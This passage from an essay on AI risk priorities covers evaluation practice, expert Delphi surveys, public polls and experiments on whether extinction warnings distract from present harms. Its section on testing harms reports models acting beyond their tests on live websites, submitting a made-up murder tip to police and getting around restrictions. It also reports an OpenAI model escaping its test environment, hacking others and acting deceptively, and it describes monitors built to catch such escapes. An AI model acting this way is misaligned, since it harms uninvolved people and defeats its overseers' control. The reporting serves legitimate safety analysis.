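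Whether a system's best or worst performance matters more depends on the harm. Someone using a model to break into a network can keep trying until one attempt works, so defenders need to know the best it can do. People who worry about misuse or loss of control therefore have good reason to measure best performance. A person whose benefits claim goes through an AI system gets one decision and needs it to be right, so people who worry about errors in public services have good reason to measure worst performance. Those who fear loss of control need to measure it too, because an agent may encounter a safeguard thousands of times, and one that works 97% of the time will sometimes fail.

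### Should testers publish what they find?

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who then ran the Alignment Research Center, argued that testers should share much more of what they learn about AI's abilities and limits. Many people who worried about catastrophe thought that publishing such findings would speed up the development they feared. Barnes led the centre's testing team at the time, so her staff faced this question in their work.

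Christiano thought a better understanding of AI's abilities could substantially reduce the danger. Developers who underestimate a system take too few precautions, and even careful developers can go wrong, for example by assuming that a system can't tell a test from real use. Governments tend to act when they see what AI can do. He expected outsiders to learn more from publication than people who work with models every day, who already have a good sense of them.

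Christiano accepted that publication might also attract investment and show researchers what to improve, but he thought part of the lost time would come back. If better AI agents brought progress forward by a day, he guessed that about half a day would return later, because people would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day would be worth about twice as much once AI was powerful, when researchers would have more realistic dangers to study, so the half day regained would make up for the day lost.

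The result depends heavily on the inputs. Christiano said he was sympathetic to estimates of the time returned ranging from zero to 0.9 days. At 0.2 days, the same calculation gives a net loss of 0.6. He described his overall view, that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times the downsides, as a wild guess.

Critics objected that companies might compete for the highest score on a danger test. Testers could prevent some of this by publishing only the best result on each task and not naming the model. Critics also argued that measuring what agents can do often requires building a better agent first, and that the calculation assumes the next leap in ability won't be catastrophic. They added that information helps only if somebody has a plan for acting on it, and that a test that finds nothing may reassure people who should still be worried.

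Another reason Christiano was relaxed about progress in agents was that he thought systems built from language models were unusually safe, because people can read and judge the steps they work through. Critics expected developers to train agents directly on long tasks instead, in ways that would be harder to follow. Developers now do train models to act as agents, so this part of his case looks weaker, but the argument for sharing information doesn't depend on it.

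On balance, Christiano seems right about publishing results and descriptions of failures, because a hospital can't allow for a weakness it has never heard of. But his calculation is about time to prepare for very powerful AI, and it leaves out people whom criminals might hurt this year with something a tester published. A score on a hacking test gives an attacker very little, so testers have good reason to publish it at once. They also have good reason to hold back a working attack until the program it targets has been fixed, because it gives an attacker almost everything he needs.

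### When the test does the damage

Testing itself sometimes causes harm. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on a test of Claude Mythos 5, a successor to the restricted model. The institute had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was then standard in the institute's hacking tests, and ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general releases. In nine of the 43 runs, it took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

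Anthropic had similar trouble in its tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a case in which an outside firm set up the test environment wrongly and left it connected to the internet. The company paused some training, and teams reassigned in response had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. Accidents during exploration led to skilled people moving from building AI to making it safer, at least for a while, and did so more directly than any argument about priorities had. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped development.

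Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude submitted a form on a real website when it should not have, or got around restrictions when it should have stopped. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than those it had reported in July and September. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot check much of that assessment.

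On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It reached a site where the public can give information about unsolved murders and submitted a tip it had made up. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little direct damage. The Philadelphia police objected that Anthropic took two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). If a detective had followed the tip in that time, it might have falsely raised a grieving family's hopes.

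The harm came from letting a system act on websites whose owners didn't know they were part of a test, and from nobody noticing for weeks. It took no advanced ability, since anyone can fill in a web form. Companies that explore in this way gain knowledge but share the risk with strangers.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor the company had already built, which looks for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The AI Security Institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

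Isolating the tests from the internet protects the public now, but it makes some failures harder to find. Lu and colleagues could run their puzzles offline without losing anything, but an agent that books travel or files documents has to deal with the broken pages and unclear rules of real websites. Testers can build copies of those sites, but this takes staff time and money, and a model may behave differently if it can tell that they are copies. Failures that appear only on the live web will then go undetected until customers run into them.

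## What experts and the public say should come first

Incident records show what has already gone wrong, and tests show what systems might do next, but planners can't tell from either whether ten thousand frauds matter more than a one-in-ten chance of a disaster. Survey researchers ask people to make comparisons like this, and the answers depend a great deal on who responds and how the researchers ask.

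### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, who answered in several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous reasons. The study looked at the five years to September 2030 and covered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, environmental damage and AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

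In September 2025, the experts rated each risk they knew about by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Substantial" harm meant up to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or something as grave as the collapse of democracy worldwide. In October and again in November, the researchers showed the experts the panel's combined answers and reasons and let them change their answers. 214 people completed all three rounds.

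The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
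|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order of these five means little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

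Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. With mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

All the experts, whatever their specialism, also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), large-scale disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5%.

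Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, ranked 8th as a concern but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more striking, or may care about something the severity scale doesn't capture. The scale does seem a poor fit for overreliance, because its ten kinds of harm include deaths, financial losses and breaches of privacy, but not dependence or weaker ties between people. A few dozen suicides after conversations with chatbots would count only as "substantial".

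### How far to trust the percentages

The percentages are averages of the experts' beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. An average of 20% could come from a panel whose members all said 20%, or from one in which a fifth were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. The experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes. The researchers used 10% only as a reference level, and small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below it. Adding up the percentages for the 18 risks doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one disaster may well cause another.

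The panel may also be more worried than experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and members rated the dangers they had chosen to study. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. In forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as at least around 800 million deaths, estimates of the chance that AI would cause one by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The stricter definition explains much of the difference between these estimates and the panel's, but probably not all of it.

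The experts ranked dangers but didn't say how much any particular measure would achieve or cost, which is a bigger limitation for anyone with a budget.

### What five years does to "present" and "future"

A five-year horizon covers both the harms that AI already causes, if they continue, and whatever much better models do before late 2030. One expert, explaining a rating for discrimination, expected that it would be hard to keep the cost of biased decisions below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. Over five years, that adds up to $100 billion, enough to count as "catastrophic". On this scale, the combined cost of many rejected loans and job applications can therefore be a catastrophe, even without a single disastrous event. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year.

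Human extinction falls in the same top category as a $100 billion loss, so the results don't show how likely the panel thinks extinction is. They also leave out everything after September 2030, including most of what longtermists care about. The study therefore can't settle whether immediate harms or long-run consequences should come first. The panel included 100 people with expertise in discrimination and 120 with expertise in dangerous capabilities, and its list didn't reflect only one camp's priorities. False information, which already misleads people every day, came within a fraction of a point of the top.

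The experts agreed more about who should act. For most risks, they gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments and regulators. Saeri and colleagues reason that a safeguard built into a model could reduce several harms at once, because the same model can help with hacking, propaganda and weapons. They don't expect such safeguards to solve unemployment or concentrated power, which they would leave to labour protections and competition policy.

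### Where specialists would spend $10 million

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, came closer to a funder's question. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of technical research, skipping those they didn't know. They said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area:

- *Importance*: solving its core problems "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
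- *Tractability*: about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. Work on predicting which abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons scored 20.22, tests for deception and persuasion 20.19, monitoring AI agents 19.70, and tests of hacking ability 19.13. Six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities. These specialists would apparently put new money into finding out what models can do, although mostly with particular dangers in mind.

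Small changes in the ratings could alter the exact ranking. Only three people rated the weapons tests. If one of them had scored the tests' importance a point lower, their promise score would have fallen to 18.78, and they would have dropped from second place to behind the hacking tests in fifth. Nine people rated the monitoring of agents, so that result is somewhat more reliable. O'Brien and colleagues call their findings directional.

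The researchers also recruited mainly by inviting people who had published important work in each area, so many respondents probably rated their own fields. All but one respondent found at least one area both important and tractable, but this is weaker evidence if they chose their careers on that basis. The researchers deliberately left out governance and the study of how technology affects society. Nobody rated audits of hiring software, so the survey can't show that testing for weapons is a better use of $10 million.

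Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, including securing the supply chain for AI and understanding how models reason internally. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need larger, longer programmes. A funder who only asks what the next $10 million would do may never start on such work.

### Why experts disagree about extinction

In 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The 1,321 who estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some people gave very high estimates. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, across several versions of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of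 respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey data in December 2024 and answers to questions about its methods in October 2025. Researchers were still using the 2023 results as their point of comparison in March 2026. The respondents had not seen agents that work on a task for a day, or the incidents of 2026, so their answers are now best treated as a record of what they thought in 2023.

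Other groups give very different estimates. The audience at a Harvard University event about extinction gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the discussion. Epoch AI describes a group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Three-quarters of that group saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Neither group is typical of the field, because its members were interested enough to attend an event about extinction or to forecast AI progress.

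In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers said their greatest worry was out-of-control AI that threatens human existence, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. This result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at an alarming 5% and still worry more about scams that are certain to happen.

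Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such differences ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. Four of the statements show the pattern:

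| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field finds two worldviews in the answers. In one, AI is a tool that people control and can switch off, and it will have no goals of its own. In the other, advanced AI is more like an agent that will try to preserve itself. Experts disagree partly about what kind of thing AI is, so they may interpret the same problem differently, as a software bug or as an early warning.

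Field also suspects that some sceptics don't know the safety literature. Of respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought that people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But most of the links between knowing such terms and views on AI risk are weak. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence", AI's tendency to seek survival and resources, had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worrying about AI may also lead people to read about it, rather than the other way round. When he gave respondents a short passage to read, their views hardly changed.

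The table includes no more than about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, so their averages are unreliable. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said those risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. It is reasonable to hold both views, but a newspaper could describe someone who does as either alarmed or sceptical.

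### What the public fears in 2026

After the warnings of September 2026, American pollsters asked directly about extinction. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Asked to choose which concerned them more, 52% chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, so a fear that most people share when asked about it alone can still be the greater concern for only a third when they have to choose.

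Quinnipiac's question separates misuse of AI from loss of control over it, and both include present and future harms. A terrorist using AI to design a virus, for example, would be misuse, but that hasn't happened. The 52% is therefore not a vote for dealing with present harms, though many reports would call it one.

The Argument (2026), an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Lakshya Jain, who presented the results, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affect their own lives. Many of these voters may also not have quite meant "likely", since agreeing with a pollster has no consequences.

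AI ranked higher in a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First. Just over a third listed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). But "AI development" could cover anything from job losses to human extinction, so the result doesn't show which harm they had in mind.

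Polls about more ordinary harms also produce majorities:

- Asked how much they trusted AI to "make unbiased decisions", 56% of Americans told YouGov (2026) "not much" or "not at all".
- The share who expect AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to the Pew Research Center (2026).
- Americans fear what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they fear climate change or cyberterrorism, according to a Chapman University survey described in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

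Neuroscience News reported that people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. But job losses over 20 years, a long-run consequence, worry more Americans than almost anything else about AI. The public seems to care more about whether a harm will reach them than about when it will come.

Some campaigners see a tactical reason to emphasise everyday harms, such as threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) uses survey data from five countries to argue that talking about these harms will mobilise more people than talking about extinction. The resulting pressure on politicians could produce rules that also reduce larger risks. Baum similarly suggested leading with near-term problems. This approach would at least suit the quarter of American voters who already expect extinction but don't base their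 vote on it.

There is more agreement about remedies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. An Associated Press poll found that eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). People can support these measures for different reasons, so the polls give little guidance on what the standards should test first.

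### Rating, ranking and dividing a budget

The form of a survey question can change which concern ranks first. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 60 worry slightly more about fraud than about losing control of AI, and 40 worry much more about loss of control. Fraud ranks first if the survey asks people to pick their greater worry, but loss of control could rank first if it asks them to rate each worry and averages the ratings.

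| Question | The 60 people | The 40 people | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you about each, out of 5? | Fraud 5, control 4 | Fraud 4, control 5 | Everyone is concerned about both |
| Which concerns you more? | Fraud | Loss of control | Fraud wins, 60% to 40% |
| How would you divide £100? | Fraud £55, control £45 | Fraud £10, control £90 | Loss of control wins, £63 to £37 |

Ratings, forced choices and budgets can produce different priorities even when people's views stay the same. Separate ratings let people express concern about everything. A forced choice makes them pick, but counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. Asking people to divide a budget records how strong their preferences are, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

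In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), members of the public judged statements about AI's future one at a time and rated most of them as fairly risky, while academic experts' ratings ranged from safe to risky. Because the public gave most statements similar ratings, there is very little in them to show what it would put first. Even the Delphi panel placed overreliance much higher when its members had to pick three risks than when they rated severity.

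None of the 2026 polls above asked people to divide a budget, although that is the decision governments face. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) describes a study of healthcare spending that compared choosing between pairs of options with dividing a fixed sum. Choosing between pairs was easier for participants and gave clear preferences, but dividing a sum revealed more about the trade-offs they would accept. In a budget question about AI, someone who feared extinction most might still give nothing to preventing it, because they thought no amount of money would work.

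Labels can also influence the answers. In a questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025), an American group that studies informed opinion, described some worries as "long term or hypothetical", including attacks on power grids and AI systems beyond human control. It added that other experts thought these concerns were exaggerated, then turned first to "immediate concerns about AI programs that are already being used". The caveat was fair because experts do disagree, but people who have just read that a danger is hypothetical will probably rate it lower. Attackers have since used AI to help them attack real networks, which makes the label look dated.

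### Who is missing from the samples

Of the 211 Delphi experts whose region is known, 79% were in North America or Europe, two were in Africa and three were in Latin America and the Caribbean. Nine of the panel worked for leading AI companies, which know the most about unreleased systems. Few people judged some of the risks, with only 34 claiming expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 in the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach decisions. About nine in ten of the researchers whom Field and O'Brien's team invited did not take part. If those with strong views about AI risk were more likely to reply, both surveys overstate how much the field cares about it.

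Most of the polls cover only American adults, who are divided by party. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Public First included Nigeria, India, Brazil and several other countries that AI surveys rarely cover, but its headline figure combines all 15 countries.

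Pollsters can correct some imbalances by weighting answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for example, weights its American answers by age, sex, race, education and region. Weighting can't add the views of children, though chatbots and fake nude images have hurt some of them, or of future generations, on whom the argument from scale depends. It also does little for small groups with direct experience of harm. A poll of 3,000 voters is unlikely to include anyone whom American police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition error, and if it did, that person's answer would count for about 0.03% of the total.

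## Experiments on whether one worry displaces another

The distraction hypothesis predicts that hearing more about extinction makes people care less about discrimination or fraud. Polls are a poor test of this because people who already worry about extinction may differ from everyone else in many other ways. Researchers can test it better with experiments, in which they choose at random who hears the warning.

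*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes psychologists' competing theories about how worry over one threat affects worry over others. In the "finite pool of worry" theory, people have limited emotional resources, so fear of one threat leaves less for the others. In a rival theory, worry spreads, so someone frightened by one danger becomes more alert to the rest.

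The pandemic let researchers test whether worry about COVID-19 displaced worry about climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that COVID-19 had reduced concern about the climate. Other researchers found that both worry about the climate and online discussion of it fell, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence as mixed. AI may be different, because a frightening story about AI could make people warier of everything AI does, whereas a virus has little to do with a warming climate.

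### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. Nobody took part twice. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search for a desired result afterwards.

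Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants each read five headlines and the opening lines of the articles. One group read about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate risks, and one about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all three groups read text in much the same tone.

In Study 1, participants rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely they thought it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how probable a problem is with how serious it would be. In Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* over the next ten years and *impact* if the problem occurred, and in Study 3 they asked about all three. These are the effects of the existential-risk headlines:

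| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
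| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | **−0.42** | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign of a real effect, but with 69 tests, luck alone would produce three or four such values. Hoes and Gilardi therefore adjusted the P values upwards.

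The warnings made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't lower average ratings of how capable AI was of causing immediate harm, or of how likely that harm was. In Study 1 they raised the capability rating for immediate harms, as we would expect if worry about one risk spreads to others.

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the one result that supports the distraction hypothesis. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, which doesn't prove that there was no effect. Study 3 is the better test because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one picked at random. The impact rating rose slightly in that study. Judging from the unadjusted P value of 0.45, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. That is good evidence against a fall as large as the one in Study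 2, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so a difference between the countries remains possible.

The impact ratings are also odd because people in Study 3 rated the impact of existential risks about the same as immediate risks, although existential risks include the end of humanity. Perhaps they gave high ratings to anything that sounded serious. Whatever the reason, a change of less than half a point on this scale is hard to interpret. The capability and likelihood ratings make more sense, and immediate risks stayed well above existential ones on both.

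The paper's title is more definite than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi call mixed for immediate harms. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release, saying that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. That seems right, at least immediately after people read five headlines.

### From a reader's mind to an agenda or a budget

The experiments measured the effect of a single exposure, so they can't show whether the effect lasts a week or what happens to someone who reads such headlines every day for a year. That reader might become steadily more worried about AI in general, or might get tired of the whole subject, including bias.

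The experiments also compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, but a newspaper editor usually has to choose between a story about extinction and a story about something else. If she runs the extinction story instead of one about wrongful arrests, her readers miss what they would have learned about the arrests. Present harms then get less coverage, even though the extinction story hasn't made any reader care less about them.

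Ratings don't show how people would divide a limited budget, since someone can rate two problems nine out of ten and still give every donation to one of them. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but their published test of the distraction hypothesis uses the three kinds of rating, none of which requires people to give anything up.

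A legislature can change its agenda without any member changing their mind. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses large AI companies of flooding the debate with possible future risks. His claim is about how an industry avoids regulation, so evidence about ordinary readers doesn't refute it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes between individuals and institutions. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but says they don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

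After the paper came out, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, publicly admitted that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He too distinguished between individuals' opinions and the coalitions that lobby for policy. He thought the argument had failed for the coalitions as well, because the safety and ethics camps had repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, even though they were reluctant to work together.

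### Which warnings persuade people

Campaigners have to decide what to talk about first. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

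Of the themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, and its highest rank was fourth, among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method can't detect displacement because a message can gain only if others lose. The scores would look the same whether or not hearing about extinction made people care less about jobs. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One message, about a chatbot that seemed a good therapist until its user began to doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for mental health. A better-written warning about extinction might have scored higher, although Trippenbach and his co-authors found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

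In focus groups run by the same team, people who cared deeply about jobs seldom connected the subject with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be better at getting people to agree than at getting them to contact a politician.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public about AI. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four want action on catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last, but the result supports the strategy they recommend.

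Later focus groups suggest that people take warnings of AI catastrophe more seriously once they have an example. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, describes sessions in July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to a script about AI. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and warnings about future risks no longer struck them as scaremongering.

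In both rounds the script used present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to introduce catastrophe. But the groups were small, there was no control group, and the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, so it can't be sure that the incident made the difference. The firm was also looking for a message that would build support for regulation. In July, participants backed its six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so it's unclear how much discussing catastrophe added.

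A longer argument can shift opinions too. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superhuman AI. He spoke for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event, as Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

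The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer, and the mean rose by only about six points, to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

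Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't separate the force of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice, the second time just after a speaker had argued for a high number. They acknowledge the social pressure. The survey also had no question about present harms, so its results would be the same whether people who became more afraid of extinction also became more bothered by fraud or less.

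Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks", and 96% did afterwards. But participants didn't have to say what should come lower on the list.

### How likely extinction must be to come first

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare extinction with other problems. Their surveys, run from July 2022 to March 2024, covered extinction from any cause, including AI, nuclear war and asteroids.

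The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% among 185 Americans and 15% among 143 Chinese people. When asked how high the chance would have to be for preventing extinction to become society's very highest priority, the Americans gave a median answer of 30% and the Chinese 40%. Most people therefore thought extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority by their own standards.

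However, 63% of the same Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" when they judged that statement on its own. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

The first of two experiments that tried to change these priorities involved 1,000 Americans. Some were first asked how likely an event that would kill everyone in a city of a million would have to be before it became the top priority. This made the larger stakes of extinction easier to see, and it lowered the median probability at which extinction would become the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But when people weighed extinction against five current issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the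 average rose only from 0.54 to 0.64, which could easily be chance.

In the other experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5% but had no detectable effect on the threshold or on their priorities.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. If so, someone who reads an alarming headline and decides that AI is more dangerous than she thought may still want the same things from her government. That would fit the results of the headline experiments fairly well. It would also mean that giving the public a better estimate of the risk might do little to change its priorities.

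I doubt they are that fixed, though, and the evidence is in the same paper.

The control groups in the two experiments answered nearly the same question two months apart. The first group averaged +0.54, leaning towards preventing extinction, and the second averaged −0.68, leaning towards current issues. That gap is about twelve times the shift that the city question produced. People's priorities may depend a good deal on which questions they are asked just beforehand. The current issues were things like schools and hospitals, so neither experiment shows how people would choose between preventing extinction and reducing harms from AI.

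### Looking for displacement in public life

Late in 2023, someone who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the safety camp posted an online forum analysis that looked for displacement in society rather than in individuals' minds. Public concern about existential risk had jumped that spring, after an open letter in March called for a pause in AI development and a statement in May compared the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. If this concern had displaced present harms, they should have lost political attention, public interest or money.

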